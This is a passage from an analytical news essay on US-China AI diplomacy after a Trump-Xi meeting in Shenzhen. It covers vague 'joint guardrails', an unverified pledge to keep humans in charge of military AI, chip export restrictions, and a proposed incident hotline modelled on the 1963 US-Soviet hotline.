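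Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed any global regulation that could "control or stifle" the technology. The next day he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A two-country arrangement might suit him better than an international inspectorate, though other countries that host AI chips would eventually have to cooperate.

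Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The agreement would be even harder to check than a limit on training, because compliance depends on what an officer inside a military headquarters does with a machine's recommendation.

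The two governments are not cooperating on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centers. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and that China's account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. Beijing would have the same reason to distrust American inspectors as it has to distrust a joint chip register.

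The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, again under the trade talks, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN. It is unclear whether that round produced anything on data centers or chips.

The incident channel is the part most relevant to deterrence. In June 1963, while negotiations over test inspections were failing, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, which needed no inspectors. If a training run in Texas failed for no obvious reason and American officials suspected sabotage, they could use a similar channel for AI to ask Beijing for an explanation before retaliating. They would still have to decide whether to believe it.
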